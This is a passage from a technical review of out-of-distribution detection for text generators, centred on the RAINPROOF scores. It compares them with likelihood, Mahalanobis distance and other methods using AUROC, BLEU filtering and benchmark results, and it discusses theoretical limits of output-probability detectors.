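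Darrin and colleagues set the detector's threshold without OOD examples, but they drew their advice on α and temperature from graphs of AUROC on LOFTER's own shifts. For the no-reference score, low values of α and temperatures above 2 worked best, so they recommend α = 0.5 and a temperature of 2. For the projection, they prefer α near 0, based on the dialogue tests.

The choice of α affects the projection enough to change the ranking. Fisher-Rao distance ranks inputs as α = 0.5 does, and KL is the case α = 1, so their detailed results show roughly how the projection would have done with these other values of α.

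| OOD conversations | Rényi projection, as reported | Fisher-Rao (α = 0.5) | KL (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DyDA | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| MELD | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

In the summary, the Fisher-Rao projection averages 0.76 on dialogue, well below the 0.84 of Mahalanobis distance. If someone had chosen α = 0.5 for the projection in advance, as recommended for the no-reference score, RAINPROOF would probably have lost the dialogue tests. α matters much less on closely related languages such as Catalan, where the three versions have AUROCs of 0.70, 0.69 and 0.66.

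The advantage of a low α may still be real. It appears on several dialogue datasets, and a single setting for all of them leaves less room for overfitting than a separate setting for each. But the AUROC would probably be lower than reported on a new kind of conversation. A fairer test would, for example, choose α on everyday conversations and measure the AUROC on meetings and phone calls.

Darrin and colleagues found settings for the no-reference score that worked consistently across their language shifts, but couldn't find such settings for MSP and energy. They note that nobody can fit a temperature to every kind of OOD input in advance, so a score that still works with a poorly chosen temperature is more useful than its best AUROC alone indicates.

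The size of the reference set needs less care. In the dialogue tests, adding texts beyond about 1,200 made little difference. A company could collect that many normal conversations quickly. However, MultiWOZ covers a fairly narrow range of tasks, so a general-purpose chatbot might need more.

### Newer tests on summarization and translation

The other tests discussed here don't include RAINPROOF, but they compare similar output-based scores with methods that use internal features. In 2022, Ren and colleagues tested their BBC news summarizer on other news and on informal conversations. The table gives AUROC for perplexity and for relative Mahalanobis distance, computed from the features of the generated summary.

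| OOD texts | Perplexity | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Reddit stories | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Forum discussions | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Perplexity detects obvious changes of genre but fails when one news publisher replaces another. The feature-based score has an advantage in this comparison because it uses 10,000 examples of general web text as well as the training data. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't use the web text, still scored 0.94 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles when computed from the summaries, but only 0.65 when computed from the input articles.

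In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) argue that averaging a text's features can hide what makes it unusual. In their toy example, every normal text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so a detector that uses only the average can't separate them.

AP-OOD replaces the plain average with several learned ones. It learns a set of vectors w_j, and each gives more weight to the tokens whose features resemble it. If z̄_j is the resulting weighted average for a new text and μ_j is the same kind of average over the training texts, the squared distance is

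d² = Σ_j (w_jᵀ z̄_j − w_jᵀ μ_j)²

AP-OOD becomes ordinary Mahalanobis distance when it weights all tokens equally and uses as many vectors as there are feature dimensions. RAINPROOF's projection also averages over tokens, so it could have the same weakness, but AP-OOD's solution requires internal features and a short training run.

Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on much the same tasks as Ren and colleagues. The table gives averages over four OOD datasets for summarization and eight for translation. In the AP-OOD paper, FPR95 is the share of OOD texts that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of normal texts, so it isn't comparable with the LOFTER figures.

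| Score | Information used | Summarization AUROC | OOD accepted | Translation AUROC | OOD accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Output probabilities | 0.64 | 63% | 0.72 | 77% |
| Entropy | Output probabilities | 0.79 | 56% | 0.69 | 78% |
| Mahalanobis | Encoder features | 0.88 | 40% | 0.71 | 80% |
| Nearest neighbors | Decoder features | 0.88 | 39% | 0.74 | 81% |
| AP-OOD | Encoder features | 0.99 | 5% | 0.75 | 75% |
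| AP-OOD | Decoder features | 0.96 | 16% | 0.77 | 70% |

Entropy is the score most similar to RAINPROOF's no-reference score. It beat perplexity on all four summarization datasets, by 9 to 24 percentage points. This supports the idea that the whole output distribution contains more information than the probabilities of the chosen tokens. But entropy does much worse than the feature-based methods in summarization. In translation, the gap is small, and even AP-OOD misses most OOD texts at this threshold.

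Hofmann and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to how many good answers each input has. A source sentence has few good translations, so uncertainty in translation probably reflects difficulty with the input. An article has many good summaries, so uncertainty in summarization may only reflect the choice among them. The researchers also write that perplexity beat every method based on decoder features except AP-OOD, which is true for FPR95 but not for AUROC, where nearest neighbors beat perplexity.

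Their explanation doesn't fit the earlier results on translation. Ren and colleagues trained the same type of English-to-French model on the same corpus and found that perplexity was worse than chance at detecting out-of-distribution inputs on most of the same datasets.

| OOD texts | Perplexity, Ren | Perplexity, Hofmann | Mahalanobis, Ren | Mahalanobis, Hofmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
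| Subtitles | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Medical | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Koran | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Average of eight datasets | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The average for Mahalanobis distance, computed from encoder features, hardly changes between the two papers, while perplexity goes from useless to competitive. Ren and colleagues trained for two million steps and Hofmann and colleagues for 100,000, with different optimizers. Longer training may have made Ren and colleagues' model more confident on unfamiliar text, but neither paper tests this. Anyone using an output-based score should therefore retest it after retraining the model, even if the data stays the same.

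Feature-based scores aren't always stable either. For summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, Mahalanobis distance on decoder features had an AUROC of 0.94 in the first paper and 0.63 in the second, possibly because Ren and colleagues fitted the normal distribution to summaries written by people, which made the model's own poor summaries stand out more.

Hofmann and colleagues call their main test of AP-OOD unsupervised because the detector doesn't train on OOD texts. But they choose its settings by how well it detects general web text, so they still need examples of unfamiliar text. Unlike the choice of α in RAINPROOF, this selection doesn't use the final test datasets.

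RAINPROOF looks strongest on changes of language, but another paper found output-based scores much less reliable there. In *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the multilingual model mBART to translate English into German, then gave it French. Most ensemble-based scores did worse than chance because the models were overconfident, as Malinin and Gales had also found for French. Mahalanobis distance on the encoder's features did best.

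With an English-to-Russian model, features did slightly worse than the best alternatives on French and on Reddit comments. But Mahalanobis distance was the only method that Vazhentsev and colleagues found to be consistently better than chance in translation. LOFTER's near-perfect results on French came from small models that were each trained on a single source language, and they may not carry over to a multilingual model that can process French confidently even without being asked to.

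## Does rejecting flagged inputs improve what users receive?

Selective generation means withholding the outputs that seem least reliable. The user gets no answer, or a person handles the request, and the remaining outputs should be better on average. Researchers can therefore also test a detector by using it as a filter and measuring the quality of what remains, as Darrin and colleagues did for translation. RAINPROOF's no-reference scores improved average quality about as much as plain sequence likelihood did. The projection helped much less, and on some texts it discarded good translations and kept worse ones.

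Judging a filter requires knowing both the average quality of the outputs it keeps and the share it withholds, because a filter that withheld everything except one perfect translation would have the best possible average.

### Setting the threshold without OOD examples

RAINPROOF sets its threshold using only normal data, so that at least 80% of that data passes. With 1,000 normal texts, the threshold is the 800th lowest anomaly score. The operator then knows roughly how many normal inputs the detector will reject, but not how many OOD inputs it will catch.

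When OOD inputs are rare, a detector that rejects a fifth of normal inputs will reject mostly normal ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 inputs are OOD and the detector detects 62% of them, the figure Darrin and colleagues use when they compare the no-reference Rényi score with likelihood. It rejects 31 OOD inputs and 190 normal ones, so 86% of the rejected inputs are normal. Rejecting them all is only worthwhile if many of the 190 normal inputs would have been translated badly anyway.

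An operator who has examples with known correct answers could set the threshold by expected quality instead. Vashurin and colleagues fit a curve that converts an uncertainty score into the average quality of outputs with similar scores. The curve never rises with uncertainty, so it keeps the inputs in the same order. The operator could withhold every output with expected quality below, say, 0.6. If higher uncertainty scores went with better outputs, the curve would be nearly flat, which would warn the operator of the problem. But a curve fitted to normal inputs may not hold for OOD ones.

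### BLEU before and after filtering

BLEU counts the words and phrases of up to four words that a translation shares with a human version, and it penalizes translations that are too short. It can be misleading for single sentences, but averages over thousands of sentences are more reliable. In the Catalan examples, "Moltes congrats!" scored 27.5 against the human version "Congratulations!", although only the exclamation mark matches. "Austràlia is not Austria" scored only 21.9, partly because the human version used "isn't".

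The table gives average BLEU after filtering at a threshold that lets through about 80% of normal texts. It covers three language shifts (Catalan, Portuguese and Afrikaans) and four domain shifts (parliamentary and medical texts in Spanish and German).

| Score used as filter | All texts | Normal texts | OOD texts | Share of all texts withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 48.1 | 53.7 | 30.8 | 0% |
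| Sequence likelihood | 55.3 | 58.1 | 35.0 | 26% |
| Fisher-Rao, no reference | 54.9 | 57.1 | 34.7 | 25% |
| Rényi, no reference | 54.8 | 56.1 | 39.9 | 32% |
| Energy | 52.0 | 56.7 | 31.9 | 23% |
| Rényi projection | 51.0 | 53.9 | 31.1 | 32% |
| Mahalanobis | 50.3 | 53.7 | 31.9 | 34% |
| COMET-QE | 49.2 | 54.7 | 32.6 | 21% |
| MSP | 46.5 | 52.2 | 26.7 | 26% |

Likelihood had the highest overall average and withheld fewer texts than the Rényi score. But Darrin and colleagues prefer the Rényi score because it removed more of the OOD texts, 62% compared with 45% for likelihood.

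A filter can raise the overall average BLEU without identifying bad translations. Filtering with the projection raised the average by only 0.2 points for normal texts and 0.3 for OOD texts, but by 2.8 overall. The overall gain was larger because normal texts had much higher BLEU before filtering, and the projection withheld only 19% of them, compared with 60% of the OOD texts. Filtering by likelihood or the no-reference scores also raised the average within each group.

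COMET-QE is designed to predict translation quality, so its gain of 1.1 points is surprisingly small. This may be partly because quality metrics disagree. On normal texts, COMET-QE correlated at 0.45 with COMET but only 0.10 with BLEU.

The results for individual datasets are more favorable to the no-reference Rényi score. They average 57.1 over all texts, which would put it ahead of likelihood, but its α or temperature seems to have changed depending on the OOD dataset, which an operator couldn't arrange in advance. Four of the tests use the same normal Spanish sentences and the same model, so the average BLEU on those sentences should stay the same if the detector's settings are fixed. With likelihood, it is 64.5 in all four tests, but with the Rényi score it varies from 62.4 to 64.8. The lower overall figure of 54.8 is therefore safer to use.

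The best filter also depends on the kind of shift. Under language shifts, filtering by the Rényi score raised the overall average by 11.5 points, compared with 9.6 for likelihood. Under domain shifts, likelihood raised it by 4.7 points and the Rényi score by 1.9.

Darrin and colleagues also tried a threshold that let 99% of normal texts through. Under language shifts, the Rényi score still withheld 35% of the OOD texts and raised the overall average by 5.4 points, while likelihood withheld 18% and raised it by 2.3. These gains aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because this test had a larger share of OOD texts. Under domain shifts, neither score raised the average by more than half a point. An operator who is mainly worried about inputs in the wrong language could therefore get a useful filter while rejecting very few normal inputs.

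### Good detection can discard good translations

Rejecting OOD inputs improves output quality only if the model handles them badly. The next table shows where it did. The "perfect detector" column shows how overall BLEU would change if a detector withheld every OOD text and no normal ones. The last two columns show the changes that likelihood and the projection produced at the 80% threshold.

| OOD texts | BLEU, normal | BLEU, OOD | Perfect detector | Likelihood | Rényi projection |
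|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 59.6 | 15.7 | +9.4 | +8.5 | +4.1 |
| Portuguese | 59.6 | 15.4 | +14.7 | +10.0 | +8.5 |
| Afrikaans | 62.4 | 23.8 | +7.2 | +10.4 | +4.0 |
| Parliament, Spanish | 59.6 | 33.2 | +8.8 | +7.5 | +7.5 |
| Parliament, German | 34.1 | 28.4 | +2.9 | +4.4 | −0.9 |
| Medical, Spanish | 59.6 | 59.4 | +0.1 | +3.8 | 0.0 |
| Medical, German | 34.1 | 52.2 | −9.1 | +3.1 | −6.2 |

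The German model translated medical texts much better than the news that served as its normal input, so a perfect detector would have lowered overall BLEU by about 9 points. The Spanish model translated medical texts and everyday sentences about equally well, so perfect detection would have gained almost nothing. In four of the seven tests, rejecting inputs by likelihood improved the average more than a perfect OOD detector would have, because it also removed bad translations of normal texts.

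The projection lowered average BLEU most on medical texts. It withheld 95% of the Spanish ones, and average BLEU fell from 59.4 on all of them to 44.5 on the rest. If these figures are averages over sentences, the withheld translations averaged about 60. It withheld 62% of the German medical texts, and BLEU fell from 52.2 to 43.6. These two tests account for most of the projection's average loss of 5.9 points on the remaining OOD texts under domain shifts.

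Withholding these texts could still be right. A company might not want a general-purpose translator to handle medical instructions at all, even if it usually translates them well. But the company would then be enforcing a rule about permitted uses, and shouldn't expect translation quality to improve.

### Do the scores track quality within each group?

A filter applies one threshold to both normal and OOD texts. Darrin and colleagues argue that its score should therefore relate to translation quality in the same way for both. Otherwise, a threshold that removes bad translations of normal texts could remove good translations of OOD ones. The table gives each score's correlation with BLEU.

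| Score | Normal texts | OOD texts | OOD texts, domain shifts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi, no reference | −0.27 | −0.38 | −0.09 |
| Fisher-Rao, no reference | −0.28 | −0.37 | −0.19 |
| Rényi projection | −0.16 | −0.35 | +0.19 |
| Mahalanobis | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.09 |
| Sequence likelihood | +0.28 | +0.06 | +0.49 |
| Energy | +0.06 | −0.13 | +0.39 |
| MSP | +0.04 | −0.14 | +0.37 |

A negative correlation is good for the RAINPROOF scores, because it means texts with higher anomaly scores tended to have worse translations. The no-reference scores have negative correlations in every column. The projection's correlation becomes positive under domain shifts, so the texts furthest from its reference set tended to be translated slightly better than the rest, which is consistent with the projection's losses on medical texts.

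Darrin and colleagues' explanation of why likelihood fails their test holds for only some quality metrics. They say that higher likelihood goes with better translations of normal texts but worse translations of OOD ones. This is true for BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's internal representations. Its correlation with likelihood is +0.25 on normal texts and −0.23 on OOD texts. With BLEU and COMET, the correlation is weaker on OOD texts but still positive.

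Under domain shifts alone, likelihood correlates more strongly with quality than any other score does, between 0.45 and 0.50 for both groups and all three metrics, so the criticism doesn't apply. The reversal must come from the language shifts, possibly because the models sometimes copied foreign words into the output with high confidence.

### Was the MSP filter reversed?

MSP was the only filter that lowered the overall average. It may have discarded the most confident translations, and the results on OOD texts support this. Among OOD texts in the domain tests, likelihood, energy and MSP all correlated positively with BLEU, so each filter should withhold texts with low scores. Filtering by likelihood raised average BLEU on the remaining OOD texts by 4.3 points and filtering by energy raised it by 2.3, but filtering by MSP lowered it by 9.9.

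A reversed sign would produce this loss. On Spanish medical texts, the MSP filter withheld 86% of the translations. The rest had an average BLEU of 41.5, and the withheld ones must then have averaged about 62. Using the MSP formula as printed in the appendix to *RAINPROOF* would make the filter withhold the better translations in this way.

The detection results also suggest a reversal, at least for Afrikaans. MSP had an AUROC of 0.83 on Afrikaans, yet the filter withheld only 10% of Afrikaans sentences and 19% of normal Dutch ones. These results are compatible only if MSP ranked the remaining sentences almost perfectly. More likely, the two experiments flagged opposite ends of the scale. But on German medical texts, the AUROC of 0.85 fits the direction the filter used, so the direction may have varied between datasets as well as between experiments.

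The published tables can't settle this, but checking the ToddBenchmark code or rerunning the filter with MSP reversed should. Until someone does one of these, the result isn't good evidence that MSP is a bad filter for translations.

### An independent test on ordinary inputs

LM-Polygraph, the benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues, includes both of RAINPROOF's no-reference scores. Its 2025 results cover seven tasks and two open models, Stable LM 2 (12 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). All the inputs are ordinary benchmark questions and texts, so the results show whether the scores can find bad answers, not whether they can find OOD inputs.

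The metric, the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), measures how much removing the least certain answers first improves average quality, relative to removing the worst answers first. Removing the worst answers first gives 1, random removal gives 0 on average, and a negative value means the method does worse than random removal.

For example, suppose there are two right answers and two wrong ones, and removing them in the order given by a score takes out a wrong answer first, then a right one, then a wrong one. The share of right answers among those left goes from 0.50 to 0.67, 0.50 and 1.00, so the gains over random removal are 0.17, 0 and 0.50. The best possible order would give gains of 0.17, 0.50 and 0.50. Dividing the score's total gain by the best possible total gives a PRR of about 0.57.

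Each cell in the next table gives the PRR for Stable LM, then for Mistral. Sequence probability is the probability of the whole answer. The benchmark abbreviates it as MSP, but it isn't maximum softmax probability. Entropy is averaged over tokens.

| Task | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Entropy | Rényi | Fisher-Rao |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a conversation (CoQA) | 0.28, 0.33 | 0.24, 0.29 | 0.26, 0.26 | 0.00, −0.04 | 0.02, −0.03 |
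| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.56, 0.63 | 0.55, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.64 | −0.07, −0.26 | −0.07, −0.29 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 0.52, 0.47 | 0.41, 0.47 | 0.08, 0.45 | 0.41, 0.00 | 0.41, 0.00 |
| School math (GSM8k) | 0.35, 0.47 | 0.43, 0.31 | 0.45, 0.36 | −0.10, −0.33 | −0.06, −0.34 |
| News summaries (XSum) | −0.09, 0.06 | 0.02, −0.15 | −0.41, −0.33 | −0.11, 0.12 | −0.15, 0.12 |
| French to English | 0.34, 0.31 | 0.31, 0.37 | 0.37, 0.42 | −0.18, −0.14 | −0.17, −0.14 |
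| German to English | 0.50, 0.45 | 0.38, 0.49 | 0.42, 0.51 | −0.18, −0.19 | −0.18, −0.20 |

(Quality is accuracy for multiple choice and math, and COMET for translation. For the other tasks, it is AlignScore, which uses a language model to check whether an answer agrees with the correct one.)

The RAINPROOF scores did worse than random, with negative PRRs, on both translation tasks, the application for which Darrin and colleagues reported gains. A lack of information would put PRR near zero, so it doesn't easily explain these negative values. Across all tasks, the Rényi score's PRR was −0.54 for answers of 7 to 24 characters. A score with a PRR that low must contain information about quality, but the test used it in the wrong direction.

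A likely cause is that the printed formulas from Vashurin and colleagues define uncertainty as the distance from the uniform distribution, which is larger when the model is more confident. If the code follows these formulas, the benchmark removed the most confident answers first. The formulas in *RAINPROOF* have the same problem with the score's direction.

A reversal would also explain why the losses on translation are smaller than the gains from using entropy. When most translations are good, removing the best ones lowers the average less than removing the worst ones raises it.

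But a reversed sign doesn't explain all the results. On multiple-choice questions with Stable LM, both scores had a PRR of 0.41, the same as perplexity and far better than entropy. Fisher-Rao also did fairly well on answers over 210 characters, the longest group, with a PRR of 0.23 compared with 0.26 for sequence probability and 0.17 for entropy. The test should be repeated with the sign reversed before anyone concludes that RAINPROOF's scores can't find bad answers. The published results give no independent support for using the scores as filters.

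In translation and summarization, the methods that performed best on average generated several answers to the same input and compared them. Sequence probability, which needs only one generated answer, was a strong baseline for short answers.

The two scores have also appeared in a fairness benchmark. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a language model treats sentences differently when only the gender of a pronoun changes. In one pair, a physician praises a nurse for "her" or "his" quick response, and the model must identify whom the pronoun refers to. Each answer gets a value from −1 (confidently wrong) to 1 (confidently right), and the fairness score is 1 minus half the difference between the two values. One model was right both times, with values of 0.993 and 0.918, which gives a fairness score of 0.96.

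Wang and colleagues mainly used perplexity to measure confidence, but they also tried Rényi divergence and Fisher-Rao distance on eight models. Falcon-40B ranked second for fairness with all three measures, while Pythia-1B ranked first with Rényi divergence and sixth with Fisher-Rao distance. These two measures can rank models differently even if they rank single answers identically, because the fairness score depends on the size of the differences. The researchers withheld no answers, so their results don't show whether using either measure to do so would improve what users receive.

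### Running time

Darrin and colleagues report the time each detector adds per input. The last column shows the total time this would add for a million inputs processed one after another.

| Score | Time per input | Time for a million inputs |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.0001 s | 100 seconds |
| Rényi, no reference | 0.002 s | 33 minutes |
| Mahalanobis | 0.003 s | 50 minutes |
| Rényi projection | 0.09 s | 25 hours |

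Mahalanobis distance also needs 40 seconds of preparation. No preparation time is listed for the projection, but the operator must first have the model answer every text in the reference set, about 1,200 texts for a set of the size discussed earlier.

For translation, the projection is the slowest of these scores and also a poor filter. It took 45 times as long as the no-reference Rényi score and improved average BLEU by less than half as much. Likelihood isn't in the timing comparison, but it should add very little time because it only averages the log-probabilities of tokens the model has already chosen.

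## When do output probabilities fail to reveal an unfamiliar input?

If an in-distribution input and an out-of-distribution input produce the same output distribution, any score computed from that distribution is the same for both, regardless of the divergence, temperature or reference used. For a text generator, this happens when the distributions match at every step.

Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. The training task didn't require features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the network's internal features for the two almost entirely overlapped. Mahalanobis distance, which is computed from those features, detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Because the network also computes its logits from these features, its output probabilities for dogs and cats must overlap too.

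If a share s of OOD inputs produces outputs that look like those of normal inputs, a detector can do no better than chance on that share, so its AUROC can't exceed 1 − s/2. The effect on FPR95 is much larger. If s is 10%, a detector that catches all the other OOD inputs must still catch half of the lookalikes to detect 95% of OOD inputs. It would then flag half of the normal inputs too, though its AUROC could still be 0.95. If s is 30%, AUROC is at most 0.85 and FPR95 is at least 83%.

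Ordinary training does nothing to prevent an unfamiliar input from getting the same output probabilities as a familiar one. As *Generative Cross-Entropy* explains, the standard loss is lowest when a classifier gives each label its true probability for every input in the training distribution. Inputs outside that distribution don't affect the loss, so a classifier can reach the lowest possible loss whatever outputs it gives them.

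### Confident outputs far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU networks, a common type, give one class a probability close to 1 when an input is extreme enough. ReLU is a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Multiplying an input by a large enough number α moves it into a region where it stays as α increases further. From then on, the gap between the top logit and the others grows steadily with α, and the top probability approaches 1.

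For example, suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits is 0.3α − 1. The top probability is 0.88 at α = 10, 0.993 at α = 20 and 0.99998 at α = 40. With a temperature of 10, it still reaches 0.99998, but at α = 370.

A detector that flagged unusually high confidence as well as low confidence could catch the most extreme of these inputs, so Hein and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they conclude that methods based on the classifier's output can't identify them. Less extreme cases would still pass, because the classifier's confidence is also close to 100% on many normal inputs.

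Hein and colleagues also measured how far random noise images had to be scaled to get 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor α was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Scaling usually pushes pixel values beyond the valid range, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to real images. However, when they moved the scaled pixels back into that range, more than 98% of the images still received over 95% confidence.

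Radial basis function networks behave differently. Their logits depend on the distance to stored training examples, and Hein and colleagues proved that their outputs are almost uniform far from those examples. The researchers also trained ReLU networks to be uncertain about noise images and about the nearby images that the networks classified most confidently. The table shows how this training changed the AUROC of MSP for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

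| OOD images | Standard training | Trained to be uncertain about noise |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 0.035 | 0.999 |
| House numbers | 0.850 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.856 | 0.852 |

The training solved the problem for noise and helped with house numbers, but made no real difference for photographs that resemble the normal ones.

The theorem doesn't cover the attention layers in modern text generators, and a sentence can't be multiplied by a number as the theorem's inputs are. The evidence of overconfidence in text generators comes from experiments. In one, Malinin and Gales's translation models confidently copied French words into their output.

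### Uncertain outputs on familiar inputs

Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, give an example in which even the best possible classifier misleads a detector. Each input is a single number x. The two classes are equally common and normally distributed, with means of −2 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1 each. The probability density at x measures how common inputs near x are in the in-distribution data.

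| Input x | Probability density | MSP | Energy, linear logits | Energy, quadratic logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (between the classes) | 0.054 | 0.50 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 (center of a class) | 0.20 | 0.9997 | −2.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 (far from both) | 0.00007 | 1.0000 | −10.00 | 8.00 |

Inputs near 0 are about 800 times as common as inputs near 6, but MSP rates 0 as the most suspicious of the three and 6 as the most normal. The classifier's probabilities are correct, because an input of 0 is equally likely to belong to either class and an input of 6 is far more likely to come from the class centered on 2.

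The last two columns use different logits that produce exactly the same output probabilities. The linear logits are 2x − 2 and −2x − 2, and the quadratic ones are minus half the squared distance from each class mean. A higher energy means a more suspicious input. The input 6 correctly has the highest energy with the quadratic logits, but it has the lowest with the linear ones, which wrongly makes it appear the most normal. Morteza and Li apply the quadratic version to neural networks by estimating the class means and the covariance from internal features.

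Ambiguous inputs are common in real data. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, but each has only one official label. Li and colleagues found that classifiers are much less certain about these images than about other normal ones. When they used these images alone as the normal data, the AUROC for detecting images from new classes was only about 0.6.

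### Is uncertainty about labels the wrong thing to measure?

Li and colleagues argue that output-based detectors measure the wrong thing. They measure whether the model is unsure which of its known labels to assign, but a user wants to know whether the input came from a different distribution. A detector can therefore flag a normal input because it is ambiguous, or miss an unfamiliar input because its features strongly suggest one label.

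Their experiments show that the second case is also common. They tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images. On average, MSP, MaxLogit, energy and entropy also accepted over 60% of the OOD images. On pictures of striped textures, every score they tried did about as well as chance.

Another test used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The same threshold on the uncertainty scores accepted more than 95% of the examples from another dataset, SNLI, which is no better than accepting inputs at random. This result is less worrying because SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may have been confident because its answers were correct.

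Several common remedies have the same weakness, according to Li and colleagues:

- **An "unfamiliar" class.** They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "unfamiliar". It recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice.
- **Training for uncertainty.** Training a classifier to be unsure about a collection of OOD images improved detection of most new classes. But it lowered accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar images, which the classifier should have been able to handle.
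- **Ensembles.** With unlimited training data, every plausible model would agree, so disagreement would vanish even though unfamiliar inputs still existed.

The argument against ensembles is the least convincing. Li and colleagues illustrate it with a classifier in which only the final linear layer could vary, and enough data determines that layer completely. Whole networks trained from different starting points could still disagree outside the training distribution, because the loss doesn't constrain them there.

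Detection improves slowly as models get larger. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal and OOD images, which gave it information no real detector would have. With the largest model they tested, the classifier still fell more than 5% short of perfect detection on a difficult dataset. They call this error irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might have reduced it.

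The argument shows that output probabilities can't guarantee detection, but they can still be useful evidence. Their usefulness depends on how often unfamiliarity and uncertainty occur together, which has to be measured for each model and each kind of shift. The argument may be weaker for text generators than for a classifier of cats and dogs, because predicting the next word requires information about grammar, topic and style, so an unfamiliar text has more ways to affect the output.

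### Is likely failure a better target?

Users arguably care mostly about bad answers, so a detector that measures uncertainty may be measuring the right thing after all. Darrin and colleagues take roughly this position when they test detectors as filters. Li and colleagues also accept that many users would rather have a model cope with a mild shift than just flag it.

This reply works well for ambiguous inputs. If a photograph shows both a keyboard and a mouse, the classifier is more likely to give the "wrong" label, so a detector of likely failures should flag it. But the reply doesn't help when the model is confident and wrong. If a classifier confidently calls an airplane a dog, neither a detector of failures nor a detector of unfamiliar inputs will flag the image.

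*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) uses OOD scores to find wrong answers. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, perplexity detected a small Llama model's wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.63. The paper's best score, which measures how far the model's internal features are from the point where it would prefer another token, reached 0.69. Looking for wrong answers instead of unfamiliar inputs therefore doesn't make the problem easy, even for a score that uses internal features.

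### What is the training distribution of a general model?

Developers of large language models often keep their training data secret. Liu and colleagues note that even when the data is public, there is too much of it to compute statistics such as the average internal feature, and a sample could easily be biased. A model trained on much of the web has also seen some text on almost any subject, so it is rarely clear whether an input is new to it. This problem may have affected the tests of RAINPROOF on the multilingual models BLOOMZ and NLLB.

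Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are usually defined relative to a deployment reference, a set of inputs that the operator considers normal. In one of Saghir's tests, non-toxic conversations count as normal and toxic ones as OOD, although the model probably saw plenty of toxic text in training.

This definition lets the operator specify exactly what counts as normal, but the output probabilities may be less informative. There is no reason to expect a general-purpose model to be less certain about a cooking question because a bank has deployed it to answer questions about mortgages. RAINPROOF's no-reference score could rate both questions as equally normal. Its projection is more likely to tell them apart because it compares the words the model is likely to use with those in the bank's stored examples.

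### Text length and reversed scores

A detector that uses a deployment reference may mostly measure length. In Saghir's spam test of scores based on internal features, the spam was on average 2.3 times as long as ordinary messages. When Saghir grouped the messages by length and drew equal numbers of spam and ordinary messages from each group, the AUROC fell from 0.919 to 0.530.

On the same spam, matching lengths instead raised another feature-based score from 0.528 to 0.805. The matched results cover only the lengths that both groups share. For Saghir's own distance score, that left 30% of the messages.

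A distance can also rank inputs backwards, even when the features contain useful information. Saghir used nine numbers to summarize how each text's internal features changed from layer to layer, then measured each text's distance from normal texts. The table shows the AUROC, after matching for length, of this distance and of a simple classifier trained on labeled examples of both groups.

| OOD texts | Distance from normal texts | Classifier with the same features |
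|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.444 | 0.644 |
| Toxic comments | 0.467 | 0.555 |
| Ironic tweets | 0.435 | 0.614 |

The reversal happened because the OOD texts formed a tighter cluster. A cluster's average squared distance from a reference point equals the squared distance to its center plus its variance. Suppose the normal texts are centered on the reference point and have a variance of 1, so their average squared distance is 1. OOD texts centered 0.5 away with a variance of 0.25 have an average squared distance of 0.5² + 0.25 = 0.5, so they are closer on average even though their center is farther away.

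Giving both groups the same spread raised the AUROC for hate speech from 0.444 to 0.545 but lowered it for spam from 0.742 to 0.636, so it isn't a general solution. Reversals also don't always occur. In ten other comparisons, Saghir found five AUROCs clearly above chance and none clearly below it.

Scores based on output probabilities or logits can also rank unfamiliar inputs as more familiar than familiar ones. Saghir calculated three such scores from the model's predictions as it processed each text, then repeated the analysis with texts matched for length.

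| OOD texts | Energy | MaxLogit | Perplexity | Distance from normal texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic conversations | 0.607 | 0.608 | 0.591 | 0.410 |
| Attempts to bypass a model's safety rules | 0.775 | 0.770 | 0.760 | 0.847 |
| Hate speech | 0.520 | 0.530 | 0.556 | 0.398 |
| Spam | 0.338 | 0.369 | 0.298 | 0.867 |
| Sports news, with world news as normal | 0.658 | 0.637 | 0.539 | 0.751 |
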